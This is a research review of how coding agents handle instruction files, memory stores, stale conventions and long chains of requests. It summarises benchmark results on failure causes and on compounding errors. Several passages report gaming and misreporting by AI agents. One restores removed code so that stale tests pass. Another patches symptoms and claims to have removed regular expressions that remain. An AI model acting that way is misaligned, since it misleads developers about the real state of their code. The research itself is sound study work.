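Written notes work well for carrying single facts between sessions. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test repository with two login modules that offer the same function, where the team has approved only one and nothing in the code shows which. Without a note from an earlier session, agents called the choice a tie, guessed, and repeated the earlier mistake every time, but with the note they never repeated it. The result was the same for Claude Haiku and a stronger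 model, with five trials each.

Naur's compiler story is about a harder case, in which group B had the right documents but didn't see that they applied. One of the failures Khatri examined is similar. The task was to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's code waited for a request to fail and then tried again. A note could have prevented this, but only if its author had foreseen the situation.

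### Do instruction files help agents finish tasks?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without instruction files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had added such files. The agents ran Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code.

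| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in share solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the agent | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Written by the agent | New tasks | −2 points | +23% |
| Written by developers | New tasks | +2.4 points | up to +19% |

All three changes in the share of tasks solved could be due to chance. The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the cost. Many of the files contain an overview of the repository, but these overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code any sooner.

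These results may understate what notes can do. Every new task came with a detailed description of the required behaviour, so agents needed other guidance less. The researchers also scored only whether tests passed, and code can pass its tests while ignoring the team's conventions.

The evidence that instruction files save time and tokens is mixed. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex on reproducing 124 small changes from ten repositories. With an instruction file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and median output tokens fell by 17%, but median total tokens barely changed. The study didn't measure whether the code was correct. The changes had at most 100 lines, and the researchers chose files that described the project's structure and conventions, so the savings may not extend to larger tasks or worse files.

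A specific warning can save work even when it doesn't change the result. The instruction file in one of Khatri's repositories includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file in its context, Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6) ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. These figures come from only a handful of tasks, and Codex showed no such saving.

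### Do memory stores help?

Software with a memory store has to choose what to save and which record to supply. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested these steps separately on 111 tasks from 90 repositories. For each task, the researchers found a lesson from earlier work in the same repository that had helped DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then gave the same lessons to five other language models. The share of attempts solved rose by 4.5 percentage points for Kimi K2.7 Code, 3.6 for GLM 5.2, 2.4 for GLM 5 and 1.1 for Qwen3.8-Max, but did not rise for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and even the largest gain could be due to chance.

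Four existing memory systems then built and retrieved their own records from the same history. In 11 of the 12 combinations of memory system and language model, agents did no better than without memory. One reason is that in 42% of the comparisons, the agent already solved the task every time without memory, so a record could lower its success rate but not raise it.

The records were often poor. In 160 of the 231 cases where memory made results worse, the memory system had found relevant history but left out the fix or buried it in a long transcript. For one task in aiohttp, a Python networking library, the useful lesson took up five lines, but one system supplied 334 lines, mostly about a different problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from solving the task in all four attempts to solving it in none. Deleting random lines from such transcripts helped almost as much as deleting the misleading instructions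 in them, so much of the harm seems to come from their length.

Memory stores can also become outdated when a developer undoes a change. Version control, which records each version of the code, can restore an old one, but *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that agents' memory doesn't use this ability, so the store may keep lessons about code that no longer exists. An instruction file in the repository, by contrast, returns to its old version along with the code.

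### When a written standard contradicts the code

Mohammadi and colleagues studied decisions that benchmark tests often miss. They put ten rules in a `STYLE.md` file, next to working code that broke either four or all ten of them. One rule required whole cents for money, but the code used decimal fractions. Another required timestamps with a time zone, but the code omitted the time zone. The agent wrote a series of handlers, which are functions that each process one kind of request. It saw each task only after finishing the previous one. A program then checked whether each handler followed the rules or the existing code.

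In all 39 trials, across four combinations of language model and harness, the agent followed the standard on every disputed rule. No agent edited the standard or the old code to remove the contradiction.

A competent language model might write money in whole cents without any instruction, so the agents may have matched the standard only because it was also the better practice. The researchers therefore reversed the roles in some trials, so that the code used whole cents and proper timestamps while the standard required worse alternatives. The agents still followed the standard.

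A second experiment measured how much harm a wrong standard does compared with having none. The existing code used the better form of all ten conventions. Each condition had ten trials of twelve tasks, and the program scored every decision in which the agent used exactly one of the two forms.

| What the agent had | Decisions scored | Better form |
|---|---|---|
| Code and a standard that agreed with it | 1,125 | 100% |
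| Code only | 1,065 | 33% |
| Code and a standard that required the worse form | 1,195 | 0% |

The 3,385 decisions come from only 30 trials, so they aren't all independent. But every trial with a correct standard scored 100%, and every trial with a wrong one scored zero. The middle row shows that good examples in the code were a weak guide on their own, and that a correct standard tripled the share of good decisions. No evaluation that counted only passing tests found an effect close to this size.

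Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than keeping it. That is right for their experiment, where all ten rules were wrong. But a real file usually mixes outdated lines with correct ones, and deleting it would lose the correct ones too.

### Why agents side with the file

Mohammadi and colleagues left open why the standard wins. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, suggest that it wins because the harness presents the instruction file to the language model as an instruction, while code arrives as the output of a tool. AI companies train language models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that a malicious sentence hidden in a web page can't take over an agent.

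Xu and Wu built 40 Python projects in which the instruction file contradicted the code, and tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. The exception was how to store money, where it followed the file less than half the time. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

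The researchers then added a sentence to the user's own instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation, and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting old code. This result fits their explanation, but agents might obey such a direct instruction regardless of the reason for their earlier choices.

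The sentence would also lead agents to copy an old practice if a team had just adopted a new rule and hadn't converted its old code yet. Xu and Wu didn't test this case, since the file was the outdated source in every project they used.

### Outdated commands and paths

An outdated command or path usually fails when the agent tries it, but code that follows an outdated convention still runs, so nothing alerts the agent. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real outdated lines from instruction files in 732 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. One came from pyflow, a program for analysing Python code, whose `AGENTS.md` lists `pytest tests/ifds` as a test command. The tests moved to another folder in July 2026, but the line remained after two later edits of the file.

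With the outdated command, agents tried the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. The test program found no tests and reported an error, but the agents had piped its output through a second program to shorten it, so the shell reported only that the second program had succeeded. In 19 of its 40 runs, Sonnet 5.5 first checked its fix with a command that ran no tests.

The agents nearly always noticed the outdated line in the instruction file, found the right tests and fixed the bug. Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 7.8 tool calls with the outdated line and 5.8 with a corrected one. With the line deleted, it again needed 7.8 because it had to work out how to run the tests. No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so every later session would face the same problem.

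### Giving each note an owner or a check

Outdated notes seem to be common. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a study by Treude and Baltes that flagged possibly outdated references in the instruction files of 23% of 356 repositories. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the files that configure AI tools had never changed since they were added.

Since agents follow these files closely and don't repair them unasked, somebody else has to keep them accurate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving each instruction an owner, a reason, an event that triggers a review and a condition for deleting it. *Codified Context* (2026) reports at least two occasions when outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. Software can help the owner catch such documents. The paper describes a program that warns the agent at the start of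 a session if code has changed but the document covering it has not, though the document may still be accurate. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest a simpler check, having the harness flag any path in an instruction file that doesn't exist.

Some notes can become tests. Suppose the shop's developers decide that `receipt.py` must get its totals from `cart.py` and never read the price list itself. They could write that rule, and part of the rule about cents, like this:

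```python
import ast
from pathlib import Path
from catalog import PRICES

def test_prices_are_whole_numbers():
    assert all(type(price) is int for price in PRICES.values())

def test_receipt_does_not_import_catalog():
    tree = ast.parse(Path("receipt.py").read_text())
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
            assert node.module != "catalog"
        elif isinstance(node, ast.Import):
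            assert all(item.name != "catalog" for item in node.names)
```

The first test catches a price of 4.99, but it would still pass if prices switched to tenths of a cent, because 12500 is a whole number too. The second test checks the structure of `receipt.py` and fails if the file imports `catalog`, whether or not the agent has seen the rule.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) automates this conversion by using language models to turn each line of an instruction file into a small program. Some block forbidden commands before they run, some search the code for forbidden patterns, and others check which parts of the system import which. For rules that need judgment, a language model reviews the change and issues a warning. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, agents with these checks followed 88.3% of the rules, compared with 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt and 50.3% when a language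 model reviewed the work.

A check can enforce an outdated rule as strictly as a current one, so it matters which code the check covers. ContextCov can check the whole repository or only the latest changes. If the rule is "use `print`" and the team has moved to `logging`, a check of the whole repository fails on nearly every file, and a developer will soon see that the rule is wrong. A check of only the latest changes would force the agent to keep writing `print`.

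*TellOnce* (2026) adds a safeguard against misreading the rule. It turns a developer's correction into a check and generates examples that obey the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate call to a language model labels the examples without seeing the intended answers. The check becomes active only if the labels match those answers and the check handles every example correctly. A clear rule with no reliable check stays as written guidance.

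Checks need upkeep as well. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of 118 failures by coding agents, reports that automatic guardrails caused problems of their own, including a false alarm that came back weeks later. Once a check works, the written rule can often be deleted. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) advises against repeating rules that a tool already enforces, because they take up context and distract from the other instructions.

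The reason behind a rule still has to be in prose, and no test will fail if that reason stops applying.

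## How do errors in an agent's mental model appear in the code?

Developers rarely see what an agent assumed about their system, so they have to infer it from the code. Some faults, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist, are obvious as soon as the code runs, but others, such as duplicated code, can pass every test.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, labelled a large set of such faults. They gave ten language models chains of 20 requests from 140 Python projects, starting a new conversation for each request. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, 5 and 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1-sol, GPT-5.6-sol, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3. A request counted as failed if the model's code failed the request's hidden tests or broke a test that had passed before. About 8.6% of requests (4,787) failed.

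GPT-5.6-sol read each failure and gave it one tag. In a third of the cases, it flagged a possible fault in the benchmark, such as a hidden test that required more than the request stated. Claude Fable 5.1 then reran those cases and the untagged ones. Of these 1,733 failures, it confirmed a faulty test in 795 and attributed 743 to the agent. The last column of the table includes these corrections.

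| Tag | First failure in a chain | All failures | All failures, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke existing behaviour | 44.0% | 27.8% | 31% |
| Left out part of the request | 10.6% | 14.1% | 18% |
| Wrong logic | 10.6% | 10.6% | 14% |
| New code that nothing reaches | 5.4% | 6.9% | 11% |
| Other error by the agent | 3.6% | 4.4% | 6% |
| Fault in the benchmark | 24.3% | 33.3% | 17% |
| No tag | 1.6% | 2.9% | 4% |

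The tags are rough. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5 chose the same tag for only 55% of an earlier set of 275 failures, and no person checked the tags. The share of broken behaviour is the most reliable figure, because the test results alone give almost the same number (29.3% of all failures).

### Names and interfaces that don't exist

Suppose an agent adds shipping to the shop's receipt but misremembers what `cart.py` offers.

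```python
# cart.py
def add_shipping(amount, collected=False): ...

# receipt.py
from cart import add_shipping, shipping_cost   # cart.py has no shipping_cost
add_shipping(1250, pickup=True)                # the parameter is called collected
```

Python reports the missing function when it loads `receipt.py`, and the wrong parameter when it reaches that line. In languages such as Rust and Go, either error stops the program from building.

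*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, on extending features in stages in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go projects. The tests for new behaviour failed in 1,304 stages. In 236 of these (18.1%), the tests did not compile with the agent's code. The agent caused 228 of those compilation failures, and 61.4% of the failures it caused were interface mismatches (missing names, wrong parameter or return types, or duplicate declarations). Interface mismatches therefore accounted for about 11% of all failed stages.

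The agents had usually been told the names they left out, so most of these mismatches don't seem to come from a lack of information. Of the omitted names, 44.1% were in the specification for the current stage and 30.5% were in one for an earlier stage. Each agent worked in a single session, so it had received both specifications, although the harness may have compacted the earlier text.

Language models also invent whole packages, the bundles of code that developers download from public registries. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that an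 average of 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install the package, and at least 23 of the names that the models suggested had hosted malware. But these models answered single questions without tools. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can correct itself, unless somebody has registered the name.

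### Old and new names in one file

Half-finished renaming leaves two names for the same thing. Mohammadi and colleagues, who had renamed the Pydantic library's `BaseModel` to `RexBase`, looked for files like this one:

```python
from valirex import RexBase

class Price(RexBase):        # new name
    cents: int

class Basket(BaseModel):     # old name
    items: list[Price]
```

In 52 attempts, researchers changed 5, 10 or 19 of the library's names, gave the model the new names, and checked which name it used for each.

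| Names changed | Only the new name | Both names |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 8% |
| 10 | 18% | 35% |
| 19 | 18% | 39% |

The models mostly kept using only the old name when five names were changed. As more names were changed, they increasingly used both the old and new names, and sometimes invented a third.

A model that writes `RexBase` in one place and `BaseModel` in another evidently had the new name available, so the cause can't simply be a missing fact. In some places, it used the name it remembered from the original library instead of the one in its context. It is unknown how often this happens with private codebases, which the model doesn't remember.

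### A second copy of existing code

An agent that needs the sum of a basket might write it again instead of calling `total`.

```python
# receipt.py
from catalog import PRICES

def receipt(items):
    subtotal = sum(PRICES[item] for item in items)   # total() does this already
    return f"Total: ${subtotal / 100:.2f}"
```

The receipt is correct until someone changes `total`, for instance to add a discount, and doesn't know about the copy.

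Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, looked for copies of existing functions in 75 chains of five requests. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3 in two harnesses. An existing function counted as copied if the new code didn't call it but did call at least 80% of the functions it calls. The share of chains containing a copy rose from 13.8% after the first request to 50.8% after the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed.

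The increase doesn't show that agents got worse as the chains grew, because a copy stays in the count once it has appeared. If 13.8% of the chains without a copy had gained one at every request, 52% of all chains would have had one by the fifth. A clearer sign of decline is that agents called 83.9% of the relevant functions they had written themselves when handling the second request, but only 69.1% when handling the fifth.

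It would be natural to assume that an agent writes a copy because it doesn't know about the original. That may be true of code that was in the repository from the start, since agents read 83.6% of the relevant functions there at the first request and 35.4% at the fifth. But they opened at least 98.9% of the relevant functions they had written themselves, and still called only 67.0% to 86.4% of them. (Seeing one line of a function was enough to count as opening it.)

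Ma and colleagues also gave Qwen3.7-plus the complete source of its earlier work, but this did not increase reuse. The model called 29.2% of its own relevant functions, about the same as with no information (30.0%). With a short list of what each function does, it called 67.8%. The list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain part of the gain.

### Rules applied in one place, and code that nothing reaches

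The shop charges no shipping to customers who collect their order. An agent could apply this rule to the card payment but not to the receipt.

```python
# cart.py
def charge(items, collected):
    return total(items) + (0 if collected else 499)

# receipt.py
def receipt(items):
    return f"Total: ${(total(items) + 499) / 100:.2f}"
```

A customer who collects one mug pays $12.50 and gets a receipt for $17.49. None of these studies counts this fault separately. The closest tag in BOBA-Bench, for leaving out part of a request, covers 14.1% of failures (18% after correction), but it also includes requirements that the agent ignored everywhere. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of four coding agents on bugs that need changes in several places, reports that all four made only partial edits on the complex bugs none fixed.

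In other cases, the agent writes the right code but doesn't connect it to the rest of the program.

```python
# cart.py
def sale_total(items):
    return total(items) * 85 // 100

# receipt.py still calls total(), so nobody gets the discount
```

A test of `sale_total` passes, and only a test that prints a receipt reveals the problem. This tag covers 6.9% of the failures in BOBA-Bench, ranging from 4% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 11% for Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected share for all models is 11%. Cuadron and Gupta describe agents that connect new code to one way of creating an object when the tests use another, or that change a neighbour of the function named in the request.

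### A fix where the symptom appears

Suppose someone adds a $20 bowl to the catalogue as `20.00` instead of `2000`, and its receipt shows $0.20. The agent could correct the price, or it could do this:

```python
# receipt.py
amount = total(items)
if amount < 100:              # looks like dollars
    amount = amount * 100
```

The receipt for one bowl is now right. A bowl and a mug come to 1270, so that receipt shows $12.70 instead of $32.50.

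*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 SWE-bench problems that need only a simple fix but that no agent had solved. The agents found the right file in all 12. In ten, they failed because they changed the code where the problem showed instead of where it began, or misjudged how much to change. One bug, in the plotting library matplotlib, doubled a figure's resolution each time a program reloaded it on certain Macs. One of the 19 agents that attempted this problem adjusted the scaling in four files that display figures. The correct fix was three lines in the function that decides what to save. Since the study selected only problems that every agent had failed, these results don't show how common such errors are in ordinary work.

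A fix in an unexpected place can still be correct. *Beyond Accuracy* found correct fixes in files other than the ones the developers had changed.

### Broken behaviour that the request never touched

Regressions are the most common tag in BOBA-Bench and account for almost half of the first failures in a chain. Most regressions broke something the agent itself had built. Tests from earlier requests in the same chain failed in 1,111 of the 1,251 cases where an older test broke.

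One case comes from cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. Request 8 asked GPT-5.6-sol for decorators, which are labels that a programmer writes above a function to give it extra behaviour. Using one of them alone was enough to register a new command:

```python
@app.argument("name")
def greet(): ...

app.has("greet")     # True after request 8, False after request 9
```

Request 9 was for decorators that work in combination, and it didn't mention using one alone. In a new conversation, the agent read the code and correctly noted that each decorator registered a command. It also searched the project's history for older behaviour it should preserve. Because the decorators came from the latest commit, it concluded that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned them. Two tests from request 8 then failed.

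The agent understood what the code did but misjudged whether anyone relied on it. It could not have found this out from the repository, because the tests for request 8 were hidden. The mistake was still avoidable, since five of the ten models passed request 9 on their first attempt, but in a normal project the agent could have read the tests.

In a second case, the agent relied on outdated tests. Claude Fable 5 had to add one function to lkml, a library that reads and writes a data format. Two of the project's old tests failed because they checked for a colon that had been removed to meet an earlier request. The agent put the colon back "so all tests pass", so the code no longer met that request. The other nine models left that code alone on their first attempt.

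Wang and colleagues found fewer regressions than BOBA-Bench did. In 7.3% of runs where the new tests for every stage had passed, later edits broke some of the behaviour those tests covered. In 3.3% of runs that ended with a working feature, the agent had broken something older. The two sets of results differ less than they seem to, because BOBA-Bench's 27.8% is a share of failures, and an older test broke at only about 2.5% of all its requests. The features in Wang and colleagues' benchmark also took 3.6 stages on average, compared with 20 in BOBA-Bench, and the agent kept the same session throughout.

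### Four causes of the same failed test

A wrong line of code often doesn't show why the agent wrote it. Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish four causes that can produce the same failed test. In the shop, each could lead an agent to add 4.99 to a total in cents.

| Cause | What happened | How a log would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never obtained the fact | It opened no file that reveals the unit | The edit needs the unit, but no earlier entry supplies it |
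| The agent read an old version | It read `catalog.py` when prices were in dollars, and a colleague then switched to cents | The edit relies on version 1, but the file is at version 2 |
| The agent didn't pass the fact to a helper agent | It knew the unit, but the helper that wrote the edit did not | The main agent has the fact, but no entry transfers it |
| The agent guessed and later undid the edit | It assumed dollars, saw a test fail and removed the line | The edit lacked a fact, a test contradicted it, and a reversal followed |

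Each cause needs a different remedy. Rereading `catalog.py` helps an agent that missed the unit or has an old version of it, but it doesn't stop the main agent from leaving the unit out of its next instructions to a helper. In one small experiment, Codex completed a tightly connected migration in two of six attempts when it divided the work among helpers, and in all three attempts when it worked alone. On twelve unrelated fixes, it succeeded every time with or without helpers.

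To tell the causes apart, a log has to record five kinds of event, each with the time and the agent responsible:

- reading a file, with its version and the lines read
- obtaining a fact, with its source and whether it came from a file, the prompt or another agent
- planning an edit, with the facts it needs and the versions it relies on, recorded before the agent writes
- running a test, with the result and the edits it contradicts
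- undoing an edit, with the result that prompted this

Ordinary logs contain much less. Mohammadi and colleagues examined a log from SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, and could recover three reads, two edits and three commands that looked like tests. Nothing in the log showed which facts the agent had taken from a file or relied on in an edit.

They then simulated 300 failures from the first three causes in the table. Counting the events could not distinguish the causes, but the full log identified the right one every time. Since the researchers constructed these runs, this shows only that the log can hold enough information to identify the cause. A real agent would have to state which facts it relies on, and it could be wrong. The log is also long. A trial with one small file recorded 34 events for three writes.

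Even a complete log leaves out parametric memory (what the model learned in training), so a program that checks only the log can report a missing fact even when the edit is correct. In the simulations, this happened in 119 of the 124 edits for which the agent had every fact it needed.

### From the symptom back to the mental model

In all four causes, the agent lacked something when it wrote the edit, but an agent with an accurate mental model can also write 4.99. The developer may have asked it to "add 4.99 to the total", and it may have taken that literally. It may have read the division by 100 and been careless. Or it may have aimed only to pass the visible test, which checks that the total goes up.

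Researchers can easily overlook explanations for wrong code other than a faulty mental model. *OmniCode* (2026) categorized the failed repairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash in SWE-agent, found that most were incorrect fixes, and attributed these to "conceptual misunderstandings of logic, invariants, and dependencies". That could be right, but a count of incorrect fixes can't establish what caused them.

Some apparent errors come from vague or unfair requests. About 17% of the failures in BOBA-Bench came from tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it. But in FeatureArc, the agent usually had the information it needed. Wang and colleagues took 60 failures from stages where the agent's own tests had passed and identified the first expectation that the code didn't meet in each. A specification stated that expectation outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12. In the other 14, the agent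 would have had to infer it from the existing code.

*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a developer's account of using mainly Claude 4.5 Opus in Claude Code, describes errors that don't look like misunderstandings. When asked for the root cause of a bug, the agent could sometimes name it, but then often said that fixing it was too much work and patched the result downstream. It also left some regular expressions (text-matching patterns) in place after reporting that it had removed them all. The developer suspects that language models learn quick patching from training data, because many programmers work under deadlines, but one person's experience can't confirm this.

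Correct code is also ambiguous evidence of what the agent believes. Suppose the developer wants to halve every bill for a day, and the agent writes `total(items) // 2`. This works even if the agent wrongly believes that prices are in dollars. The false belief causes no harm until a request depends on the unit.

Repeating the edit under controlled conditions would give better evidence than the code alone. Mohammadi and colleagues propose copying an agent's work just before an edit and continuing from that point several times. Some runs would include the fact the agent needs, either early or late in the context, and others would include irrelevant text of the same length instead. If the agent writes 499 whenever it has the unit and 4.99 whenever it doesn't, the missing fact explains the error. If it writes 4.99 in both cases, the developer should look for another cause, starting with the wording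 of the request.

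## What happens when an agent keeps building on its own code?

Suppose an agent waives a shop's shipping fee on orders above $50 by writing `total(items) > 50`, although `total` returns cents. A week later, the developer asks for free gift wrapping on orders above $80. In a new conversation, the agent reads the existing condition, assumes `total` returns dollars, and adds `total(items) > 80`. The new line matches the existing code and repeats its error. In a long project, the code is often the only record of earlier requests, so an error in it can mislead even an agent that reads it carefully.

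Researchers measure how much this matters by giving agents chains of requests and letting them continue after a mistake. The two largest recent tests are BOBA-Bench (November 2026) and FeatureArc (October 2026).

### Twenty requests in a row

BOBA-Bench has 280 chains of 20 requests each, which Cuadron and Gupta drew from the histories of real projects. Language models wrote each specification from the tests that the developers had added at that point, and the same tests serve as the hidden tests. Nobody told the agent whether it had succeeded, and it started each new request in a fresh conversation, working from the code it had left after the previous one.

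Each model attempted every chain eight times. A chain counts as completed if the final code passes all the hidden tests. A stricter score also requires that every request passed when the agent submitted it and that no working test ever broke. The last two columns of the table come from a separate experiment in which the model was given code that already passed every test and handled one request.

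| Language model | Chains completed | Chains with no failure at any point | Requests completed within chains | One request, developers' code | One request, its own verified code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 84.0% | 96.5% | 95.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 80.8% | 94.8% | 91.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 75.2% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 73.2% | 95.1% | 92.8% |
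| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 73.0% | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 73.9% | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 74.2% | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 71.8% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 68.8% | 95.1% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 66.2% | 94.6% | 91.3% |

On average, the models completed about 95% of single requests on correct code but only 51% of chains. The share of requests completed within chains, 66% to 84%, is lower than 95% mostly because a request counts as completed only if the tests of earlier requests pass too. If an agent breaks the receipt at request 3 and never repairs it, requests 4 to 20 all count as failures, even if the agent does each one correctly. Of the 55,545 requests graded on the models' first attempts, 27% were incomplete, but about two thirds of those were incomplete only because an older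 failure was still there.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the gap between single requests and chains. As long as a chain has had no failure, each further request brings the first one about 4.5% of the time. The chance of getting through all 20 is then

0.955^20 ≈ 0.40

which is close to the models' average on the strict score, 39.6%. Small differences in this rate matter a great deal. It was about 6.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and Opus 5.5 finished twice as many chains without a failure. To finish nine chains out of ten that way, an agent could fail only about one request in 190.

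This arithmetic assumes that every request is equally risky, but some are harder than others. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were unrelated. The failure rate was also not quite constant. GPT-6 Astra's rose from 3.3% in the first five requests to 6.7% in the last five, while Kimi K3's barely changed. Chains that are still free of failures near the end are probably the easier ones, so a model's performance could decline somewhat even if its failure rate stays steady.

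Faulty tests make the scores too low, since they caused about 17% of all failures. If they also caused about 17% of first failures, the agents' own failure rate would be about 3.7% per request, and the strict score would be around 47%.

More chains pass under the ordinary score than under the strict one because agents sometimes repair earlier damage. On the first attempts, 1,697 of 2,800 chains broke at some point, and 360 of those 1,697 passed every test at the end. But only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, and those that did usually recovered within one or two requests.

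Changing the harness didn't help Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6-sol, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3-Flash. On 58 of the chains, they completed no more in Codex, OpenHands or pi than in the basic harness that Cuadron and Gupta used for the main results. Remembering the projects from training doesn't seem to explain the ranking. Three of the Claude models could continue 14% to 19% of sampled code changes from these projects almost word for word, but they weren't measurably better at the projects they remembered.

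### Does it matter who wrote the code, or whether it is right?

An agent could do worse on chains because it writes code that is hard to extend or because it builds on its own undetected mistakes. To separate these causes, Cuadron and Gupta gave each model the same next request on two versions of a project, one with the developers' solutions to all earlier requests and one with the model's own solutions, which it had retried until each passed the hidden tests.

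The difference was small. Across eleven models (the ten in the table and GLM-5.2), success averaged one point lower on the model's own code than on the developers' code, with individual models ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Only Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 had a gap that chance would not easily explain.

The comparison may make agents look somewhat better than they are, for two reasons. Depending on the model, 40 to 64 of the 140 projects never produced a verified starting point, so the hardest projects dropped out. Cuadron and Gupta also removed 14 chains in which a model failed a hidden test on its own code but passed it on the developers' code. They reasoned that such a test relies on details of the developers' solution that no specification mentions. Removing these chains is fair to the agents, but it also excludes cases in which the agent's code really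 was the worse place to start.

Undetected mistakes had a much larger effect. In another experiment, the researchers had a model continue after an undetected mistake and counted only failures of the next request's own tests. The failure rate was an average of 18 percentage points higher than when the model continued after a verified success. Part of that increase arose because requests that follow failed ones tend to be harder. To account for this, the researchers had three of the models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' code.

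| Language model | Failed on the developers' code | Failed after its own undetected mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

A single undetected mistake therefore roughly doubled GPT-6 Astra's failure rate and more than quadrupled Kimi K3's. Claude Fable 5's increase could be due to chance. The runs for Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 also used different reasoning settings in the two columns, so their exact ratios are uncertain.

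Starting a new conversation on the same broken code didn't help. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6-sol failed about as often as when they continued the old conversation, and Claude Fable 5 failed 4 points more often. A new conversation removes stale text from the context, so the harm comes mainly from the agent rereading the mistake in the code.

Failure rates are higher still when more defects remain in the code. Kimi K3 failed 12% of later requests when no earlier defect remained, 18% with one, 39% with two and 80% with four. These figures don't isolate the effect of each defect, because a chain with four defects was probably hard from the start.

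### One feature in one continuous session

An agent in BOBA-Bench might build on its mistakes because it no longer has the conversation in which it made them. In FeatureArc, the agent keeps its session for the whole task, though the harness may compact older text. Each of FeatureArc's 73 tasks extends a single feature over two to ten stages. In one task, the first stage adds a function that starts a run and returns its identifier, the second adds another that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and the third lets the feature accept files.

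Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Across all ten, the code passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs, but the final code passed the tests for the whole feature in only 28.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 83.6% to 49.3%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 52.1% to 17.8%. The other eight models were GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen 3.8, Doubao 2.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Hunyuan 4 Preview.

Compounding explains part of this drop too. Agents that had passed every earlier stage passed the next one 70.1% of the time. For a feature with two stages, that predicts a success rate of 0.627 × 0.701 = 0.44, and the actual rate was 44.4%. For five stages, the same calculation gives 15%, but only two runs (1.5%) on tasks with five or more stages succeeded. There were few such tasks, and they may be harder for reasons other than the number of stages.

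Agents passed the next stage's new tests 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, compared with 22.6% after failing one. Differences in task difficulty alone could produce this gap, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents at the same stage of the same task. The gap was nearly as large, 72.6% against 29.0%. But the agents that failed the earlier stage are probably weaker on average, so the experiment in BOBA-Bench, which compares each model with itself, is better evidence of cause and effect.

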